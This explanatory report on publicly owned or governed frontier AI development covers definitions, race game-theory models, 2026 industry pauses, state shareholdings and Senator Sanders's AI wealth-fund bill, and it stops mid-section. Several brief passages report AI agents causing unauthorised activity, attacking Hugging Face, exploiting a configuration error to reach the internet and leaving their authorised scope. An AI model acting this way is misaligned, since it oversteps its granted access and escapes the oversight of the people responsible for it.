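# Public development of frontier AI: the case for it, its forms and its effect on safety

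## What makes the development of an AI model public

Public development of frontier AI means building the most capable general-purpose AI models with public ownership, governance or participation. Private companies now build almost all of these models. Governments and universities have trained models too, but none of theirs has yet reached the frontier, so the subject consists mostly of proposals, small precedents and comparisons with other industries.

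The idea of developing AI publicly is a few years old. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, point to a 2019 *New York Times* article that called for a public research consortium. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of advocates, credits the phrase "public AI" to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write on technology and democracy. Supporters want cheaper access, competition with a handful of large firms, democratic control, independence from foreign suppliers and, sometimes, safer models. Whether public development would make models safer is a narrower question than whether it is a good idea overall, and it is hard to answer while people use "public" to mean half a dozen different things.

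### How a model comes about, and who decides

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a model into six stages. The report is a review of the science, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies.

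Developers first collect text, images and sound from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They can already affect safety at this stage, for instance by leaving out documents that contain dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a law firm's summary of the same review, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few organisations try.

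Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training the developer refines it, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and tests it between rounds until it meets the specification. Developers use some of these tests to look for dangerous abilities. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Engineers then combine the model with other software to make a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Release can mean use inside the company only, customer access over a connection the company controls, or open weights, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. After release, the developer monitors how people use the product and updates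 it.

A private company makes all of these decisions itself, within the law. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold, and estimates the remaining risk. If a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company does not deploy it until the risk has been sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also cover its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

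Nobody in this chain answers to voters. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. If a public body gained a say only at release, the company would already have chosen the data, used the compute and perhaps put the model to work internally.

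### Four properties that share one word

Vincent and colleagues define public AI as models that the public can access and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Later authors define the term differently. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, include any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, from chips to applications, but exclude regulation and open-source projects without state backing. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, adopt a definition from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university research group, that includes regulation in the form of utility-style rules for private AI firms. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, analyse the word "public" most carefully, asking separately whether the public can use something, whether it serves public goals, and who controls, funds and produces it.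 They conclude that public AI requires public control but not state ownership.

Four properties are worth distinguishing when the question is safety. *Public ownership* means that a state or another public body owns the model, the laboratory or shares in the company. *Public governance* means that a body answerable to the public has binding power over how a developer builds or releases a model, whoever owns it. *Public participation* means that members of the public, and not only officials, contribute to decisions about the model. *Openness to inspection* means that people the developer does not direct can examine the model. Their access can range from typing questions into a chat window to having the weights, training data, code and documentation.

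Public funding and public access are deliberately left off that list. Funders gain influence over a model only if they attach conditions to their money and enforce them. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial AI systems every week without gaining any power over them or being able to see how they work.

Having one of the four properties does not guarantee the others. A ministry can own a laboratory and keep the public out. An agency can have the legal power to veto a private firm's releases and use it in secret. A company can consult a panel of citizens without being bound by what they say. Vincent and colleagues observe that most proposals for "democratic input" to AI assume a model that is private and otherwise undemocratic. A company can also publish everything about its model while giving outsiders no say in what it trains next. Vincent and colleagues add that the same model with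 the same weights may be public, private or open-source. The properties belong to the institutions around a model, so testing the model cannot reveal them.

### Six hard cases

Actual arrangements mix the properties. Six awkward ones, with the people who could hold back a release in the last column:

| Case | Public ownership | Public governance | Public participation | Open to inspection | Who can hold back a release |
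|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified government laboratory | Yes | Yes, through ministers and perhaps legislators | No | Not to the public | The government |
| Private company with open weights | No | No | No | In part: weights, often without training data | The company, until it publishes |
| Company with a passive state shareholder | In part | No | No | No | The company's management |
| Public benefit corporation under a foundation's control | No | Very little | No | No | The foundation's board, if its powers hold |
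| Nominally private company under state direction | Varies | Only so far as the state answers to its citizens | No | Varies | Officials, often informally |
| Tax-funded university model | Usually | Weak | Seldom | Often in full | The researchers |

The classified laboratory is subject to some outside governance despite its secrecy. Ministers can give it binding orders, and a legislative committee may be able to question those ministers. Inspectors with security clearance could examine its models, which would count as outside scrutiny so long as the laboratory did not direct them. The rest of the public would have no way to find out whether the ministers, the committee or the inspectors were doing their job.

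Sieker and colleagues rate the open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek as public only to a limited degree, because the companies are not transparent about training data and processes. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI also releases the data and code for its model, OLMo, but the institute is a private body that no public body can overrule. On the six-step scale that Sieker and colleagues propose, OLMo is on the fifth step and Spain's Alia on the sixth, because the Allen Institute trained OLMo on Google's computers, whereas a public centre in Barcelona built Alia on public ones. This is a sensible way to rank independence from commercial suppliers but a poor guide to safety, since who owns the chips has very little to do with who would stop a dangerous release.

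A state that holds shares in a company but never votes has a claim on the profits but does not influence the managers' decisions. The stake might matter for safety later if the state became an active owner.

The public benefit corporation is the case with the most misleading name. It is a privately run, for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI has this form, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, describes a safety committee of the non-profit's board that can "supposedly" halt a model's release, and a commitment that directors will consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If these provisions work in practice, they are a serious check, but a private one. State attorneys general in the US supervise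 charities, which adds a little public governance from outside.

A private company directed by the state is harder to classify. Sitaraman and Parek call this "state-corporate fusion" and find it in China, where the government supplies venture capital to AI start-ups and holds stakes in them, and in the United Arab Emirates, where members of the royal families invest in AI privately and also head government agencies. They warn that outsiders can hardly tell whether a given action serves the public or an individual's gain. Officials in such a system can have very strong control while public governance stays weak, because the definition requires a body that answers to the public. Governments do so to different degrees, and people will disagree about how much is enough.

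University models receive the most public money but often have the least public direction. Governments mainly provide the funding, and the universities and institutes largely guide themselves, an arrangement Sitaraman and Parek call networked collaboration. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) gives OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions developing fully open models, as an example of public AI. Switzerland's Apertus and the earlier BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer, are models of the same kind. Anyone can inspect such models in unusual depth, but the academics who make them would normally decide whether to delay one.

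### Regulation and sovereign AI

A public developer builds AI models itself, whereas a regulator makes rules for the developers that build them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The laws constrain the company, but it still bases its practices on its own Preparedness Framework, and its own leaders still make the decisions.

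The boundary of public governance is blurry. An agency that must license each model before release exercises public governance, even if the government has never trained a model, because it has binding power over that release. General rules that leave the decision about each model to the developer don't count as public governance.

Vincent and colleagues argue that states should build AI as well as regulate it, because building gives public bodies practical experience that they cannot get from hands-off regulation, and because citizens can take part in a public service more easily than in drafting technical rules. They concede that a public model has to be good enough to compete with private ones, or people will ignore it. The Public AI Network makes the stronger claim that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it. This objection to regulation has less force for safety,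 where slowing development is often what is needed. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier calls for both a public option and stronger democratic institutions to govern all of AI. The public option would run beside private services and set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match.

"Sovereign AI", which a country can build and run without depending on foreign companies or governments, is another distinct aim, though it is often pursued alongside public AI. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, argue for public AI partly because a small group of non-European firms increasingly develops and governs the AI that Europe relies on. Sitaraman and Parek report that Japan's programme grew in part from a wish to rely less on American companies. But a country can also achieve independence through a private domestic company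 with none of the four public properties. Independence does not make a model less likely to fail or harder to abuse, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals may even rush development.

### What would count as safer

In this report, safety means fewer accidents, less misuse and continued human control of the system. An accident is an unintended failure, such as false medical advice or faulty code in a critical program. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with the system's help, such as fraud, a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. Humans lose control when a system operates outside anyone's command and they have no clear way to regain control. Bengio and colleagues cover the same risks under malicious use and malfunctions, and add systemic risks, including job losses and the erosion of people's capacity to decide for themselves. Public ownership may well affect those systemic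 risks, as it may affect prices and market power, but a model can be cheap, fair and widely shared and still be unsafe.

The parts of safety can also conflict. Wider access to a model's internals helps outsiders find faults, but it also helps attackers remove safeguards. Vincent and colleagues count transparency among the benefits of public AI, but accept that for some models it may be in direct tension with safety.

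Suppose a developer has finished a model, and its tests leave open whether a novice could use it to make a biological weapon. The developer can release it next week with filters, hold it for two months of further tests, or keep it in-house. The decision will change only if someone else makes it, if the same people's goals change, or if they learn something new. To affect the decision, a state shareholding, a public laboratory, a citizens' panel or a large group of outside examiners would have to bring about at least one of these changes.

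## The argument that competition for profit makes AI less safe

Most people who expect public development to make AI safer start from the incentives of private companies. A company that holds back a doubtful model for two months gives its rivals a two-month opening. If it releases the model and something goes wrong, other people suffer most of the harm. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Safety work costs time.
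2. The developer that reaches the market first gains the most.
3. A developer bears only part of the harm that its models cause.
4. So private developers do less safety work than would be best for everyone.
5. A public developer would do more.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers in a race have fewer months to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones arrive, and that fierce competition gives them a reason to move staff and AI labour out of safety research.

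Economists call the kind of harm described in step 3 an externality, meaning harm from a decision to people who had no part in making it. For example, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These organisations have no say in how OpenAI trains or contains its agents.

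The first four steps are about competition, while the conclusion is about ownership. Much of the trouble with the argument lies in that gap.

### Two laboratories, two speeds

Suppose two laboratories are racing to build the same powerful system. Each can be careful, with a 1% chance of disaster if it wins, or fast, with a 10% chance. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time. A lab gains 100 if it wins without a disaster, gets nothing if the other lab wins safely, and loses 100 in any disaster, whoever caused it. These are a lab's average results:

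| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 48.5 | 0.8 |
| Lab is fast | 71.9 | 35 |

If the fast lab has a careful rival, it wins without a disaster 81% of the time (90% of 90%), which adds 81 to its expected payoff. A disaster happens 9.1% of the time, nearly always through the fast lab's own fault, and subtracts 9.1, so the expected payoff is 71.9.

A lab does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (71.9 instead of 48.5) or fast (35 instead of 0.8). So both labs go fast and get 35 each, when they could have had 48.5 each by being careful, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 1%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The labs are neither stupid nor ill-informed, and both would sign an agreement to be careful if somebody could enforce it.

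If one owner held both labs, it would consider their combined result, which is 97 if both are careful, 72.7 if one is careful and one fast, and 70 if both are fast. The owner would therefore make both labs careful. This is the basic case for merging rival projects, and it applies equally if the owner is a private monopolist.

The two labs in the table could instead be publicly owned, each by a different state. If each state wants to win as much as a company does, the numbers in the table stay the same and both states go fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this might happen between the United States and China. Officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and the secrecy of a race would make it harder for the public to debate that risk.

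A supporter of public ownership can reply that a state should care more about a disaster than a company does, because the victims include its own citizens. That's a fair point, and it helps somewhat. If each side's loss in a disaster rises from 100 to 1,000, a state now does better to be careful when its rival is careful. But when its rival is fast, it still does better to be fast unless the loss passes 3,900. Against a fast rival, caution lowers the chance of disaster only from 10% to 9.1%, and the state gives up most of its chance of winning. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss cancels out of the comparison, and the rivals race however large the catastrophe would be.

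So two states that took the harm to their citizens seriously could both stay careful if each trusted the other to do the same. The two companies in the original table could not, because a company gains by going fast even when it trusts its rival to be careful. This is an advantage of public owners, but it depends on each state being able to check what the other is doing.

### Adding teams, and what they know

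*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a more general version of the race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

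A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*. More teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) raise the danger. A higher µ lowers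 it, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

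Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three rows, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is weak.

More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capability. When everyone can see how far ahead the leader is, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front. This seems to count against the hope that openness will make AI safer, but the result is fairly narrow, because the teams learn only how capable their rivals are, not how careful they are being, and can't copy each other's work. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

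The model leaves out profits and people outside the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster gives every competitor the same payoff of zero. Teams still cut corners because they want to win and dislike losing to the others. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. It isn't obvious that public ownership would lower enmity, since two hostile governments may each see the other's success as a military threat, while two companies may only be competing for customers.

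### Two separate causes of haste

Companies may hurry because they ignore harm to others or because being first is profitable. An owner who cares about that harm would remove only the first cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each cause contributes.

In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety work and research on stronger models. They pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule limits research at all three, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan then removes the causes of this gap in risk one at a time. Removing the prize for arriving first closes over 90% of the gap, but the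 figure depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages don't deserve much weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. Gan also set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. This method attributes to the contest all the haste that the model's other causes can't explain. The direction of the result is easier to believe, since a developer that took all the harm into account would still want to be first.

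In the model, when a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. A careful public lab that joined a field of private ones would be in this position. It would also be under pressure to speed up because, as Vincent and colleagues concede, people will ignore a public AI model that can't compete.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

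In February Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change directly illustrates the race argument because it made the company's caution depend on its rivals' position. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which stated that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

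The companies then slowed down a little. In August, a month after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused training again because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters).

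On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive also announced a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). He said no incident had prompted the decision. He argued that six weeks is substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

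OpenAI's actions may be weak evidence against the claim that private developers underinvest in safety. The company acted after its own systems had failed, and ordinary commercial prudence could explain much of its response, since an agent that ignores its limits is also a bad product. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, if the company gave something up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can verify the new one, and that the company released new products on schedule in September and November. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

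According to the same blog post, however, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. So the delay was probably real, and the company did expect safety work to take time and money.

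Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The delay also came when Anthropic was progressing much faster overall. Weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

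The heads of the AI companies largely accept the race argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and called for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

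They have found it harder to agree on an actual speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list domestic and foreign competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Some kinds of coordination between companies are also legally difficult and would need government support, as Amodei admits in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

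The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. By 3 December, the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

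Amodei answers the race argument with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts good staff, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing candidates. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is one insider's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. He also acknowledges that a leading lab speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate.

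In 2026, companies gave up weeks or months for safety, on terms they set themselves, and Anthropic withdrew an older promise that could have required it to give up more time. These events contradict the crude version of the argument, that companies never give up time for safety, but they don't rule out a weaker version, that competition limits how much they give up. There was no public frontier developer that year, so how one would have behaved is unknown.

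### Reputation and liability

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept that frontier developers have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and bring on regulation. They doubt that these incentives are enough, because the most serious risks, such as those to national security, are externalities that markets handle poorly.

Concern for its reputation gives a lab a reason to be careful only if people can find out when it isn't. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which, with some probability, the public discovers that a team has skipped its precautions, nobody adopts its product, and it earns nothing. Under the same rule, a fast lab in the example of the two labs forfeits its prize if customers discover how it won. A lab then does better by being careful if the chance of discovery is above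 29% when its rival is careful, or above 76% when its rival is fast. Those are high probabilities for an industry whose customers can't see how it tests its models.

Liability makes the developer pay for the damage it causes. In the example, damages of 700 on top of the shared loss would make caution a lab's better choice whatever its rival does. That is far less than the 3,900 needed when each side only minded disasters more. A lab can always reduce its own damages by being careful, even when a reckless rival makes a disaster likely anyway. This resembles *To regulate or not* (2019), a race model in which a setback hits only the developer that cut corners.

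A payout of 700, however, is seven times the prize, and a company can't pay out more than it has. Somebody also has to prove which model caused the harm. Liability should therefore work much better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that the race argument is mainly about.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing part of this deterrent, the threat of a lawsuit after the event, with checks beforehand. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. The plan's value depends on how strict the certifiers are.

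### Correcting the incentive without owning the laboratory

If the trouble lies in the incentives, a state can change them without buying or building anything. Here are four ways to do it in the two-lab example, with the level at which caution becomes the better choice:

| Change | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner counts more of the harm: loss in any disaster | Above 389 | Above 3,900 |
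| The lab that causes a disaster pays damages | Above 275 | Above 698 |
| Customers may discover that the winner was fast | Chance above 29% | Chance above 76% |
| A regulator fines every fast lab | Above 23.4 | Above 34.2 |

Separate public laboratories would fall under the first row, the weakest remedy when a rival is already racing. A fine needs to be only about a third of the prize, because the lab pays it whether or not a disaster happens. But the regulator must be able to tell a careful lab from a fast one. The labs are labelled in the example, but a real regulator has to judge training methods, test results and security at companies that know far more about them than it does.

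Advocates of public AI argue that governments should build AI as well as regulate it. Vincent and colleagues argue that even utility-style regulation is no substitute for the practical experience of building models. They add that a public model could serve as an example for technical standards, and would let public bodies govern the development of AI systems as well as monitor their use. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal call for publicly run computing and models alongside rules for private firms. They expect that government staff who built AI systems would also be better at judging the ones that companies sell.

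This is a good argument for having public experts who train models, but a weaker one for a public developer at the frontier, because a regulator can get some of the same knowledge by other means. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds ever better AI), and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access would see real training runs at the companies that matter most. According to UA.News, Amodei considers law the only way to ensure widespread compliance. He has an interest in that conclusion, since a rule that binds everyone puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. The reasoning is still sound, and both labs in the example wanted an enforceable agreement for the same reason.

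Ball is more sceptical of a central regulator, which he expects to adapt too slowly to the technology. He prefers competing private certifiers, with safeguards to stop them from undercutting each other's standards. Ownership has an advantage over slow regulation because an owner can order a halt to a training run that looks dangerous without first writing a rule or winning a court case.

Regulation can cover more of the race than a public laboratory can, because it applies to every developer in a country, while a public laboratory that runs beside private ones controls only its own models. A government could cover as many developers by taking over all of its domestic laboratories, but neither approach would give it control over foreign rivals.

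Public ownership could change the owner's reason for wanting to win. A public laboratory would not have to please shareholders or raise money from investors, so it could let a rival go first. It would still have to answer to a government that might want military power, prestige or a success before the next election. Economic models can't show whether public owners resist these pressures, and the safety records of public agencies in other industries are better evidence.

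## Public shares in AI companies and full nationalisation

A government that wants a say over an existing AI company does not need to buy all of it. Shares usually carry two separate rights, a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide when a model is ready for release. A state shareholder therefore stands some way from the decision that matters most for safety, and its reach depends on the kind of shares it holds. From weakest to strongest, the main arrangements are:

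1. A *passive stake*: the state owns shares but leaves the decisions to others.
2. A *golden share*: the state can veto certain named decisions, however little of the company it owns.
3. *Voting shares with board seats*: the state takes part in every decision that reaches the board.
4. *Full ownership*: the state appoints the company's leaders and can give them orders.

The US government already uses the first two. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid grants to the chipmaker Intel into a passive 9.9% stake, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*. The deal gave it no seat on Intel's board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By April 2026 the shares were worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration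 weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The government also holds a golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions.

These are two of the 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has acquired stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Earlier governments bought shares mostly in wars and crises, and with Congress's approval. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, calls the current portfolio improvised and says no legislation authorised it.

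### Senator Sanders's bill

The most detailed proposal for public shares in AI companies is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

The tax is half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right policy institute, explains how this works. Only new shares count under the bill, so a company with 100 shares can't transfer 50 of them and must instead create another 100 for the Treasury. The existing owners keep all their shares, but each share now represents half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issues shares, including to staff, it must issue the same number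 to the fund, so the public half never shrinks. The rule applies separately to each class of shares, so if a founder holds special shares with extra votes, the fund receives just as many of them.

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that this would include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. (The $1,000 would be paid yearly, not monthly as the headline says.) The revenue threshold is odd from a safety perspective, because a maker of server computers would have to give up half its shares, while a laboratory that trained a very dangerous model but sold almost nothing would give up none.

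Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI work. A laboratory now funded by its parent company would then have to find its own money, which could increase the pressure on it to sell products quickly.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in the companies, and could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One would need experience with AI systems, and another would have to represent public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare,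 public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even when doing so hurt the company financially, and nobody could sue them for it.

This is a real transfer of power, as Sanders intends. He told reporters that the votes would let Americans prevent AI developments that harm them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But two features of the text weaken it as a safety measure.

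Half of the votes is one short of a majority. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* promises the government "equal representation" on each board, which means a board can tie. A tied motion normally fails, whether it is to release a model or to stop a release, so the outcome depends on which side needs the vote. At OpenAI, where management approves releases, a tie would leave management free to go ahead unless the board changed that rule, and the state's directors would need at least one ally to change it. The bill itself has no clause on releasing models. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign plan by Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, avoids the tie by calling for "Democratic Board Control" with 50% plus one of the board.

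The second is a ban on the commission using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This is an ordinary protection for customers against a common owner raising everybody's prices, but it could also stop that owner from slowing all the laboratories at once. A commission that told OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by the same three months would arguably break the law that created it. American Action Forum doubts that the ban would work, because directors with identical goals will tend to vote identically. If that's right, the bill would be worse for competition than its sponsor claims, but better for safety.

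### The 5% offer

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The government would pay nothing and hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier.

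The offer resembles OpenAI's plan from earlier in the year, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Roll Call quotes the proposal among the company's ideas for dealing with risks such as job losses. The Sanders bill also uses the words "wealth fund" and cites OpenAI's plan as support. But the reports of the 5% talks describe a share of the gains and mention no votes or board seats.

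The gains would also be small. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of its value each year, as Sanders's would, each American would receive about $6 a year.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary. Investors in AI companies told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The timing gives their suspicion some support, since Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days earlier and the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios suggests that Altman's other proposal that week, an international forum for AI standards, could let the government invest without regulating so heavily. If the government received a stake in exchange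 for lighter regulation, the public would lose some protection in return for a few dollars per person.

### National laboratories and a computing utility

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose the most far-reaching of the recent American plans in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. The companies' models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors give up on the companies, they want the government to take them over and divide their work in two.

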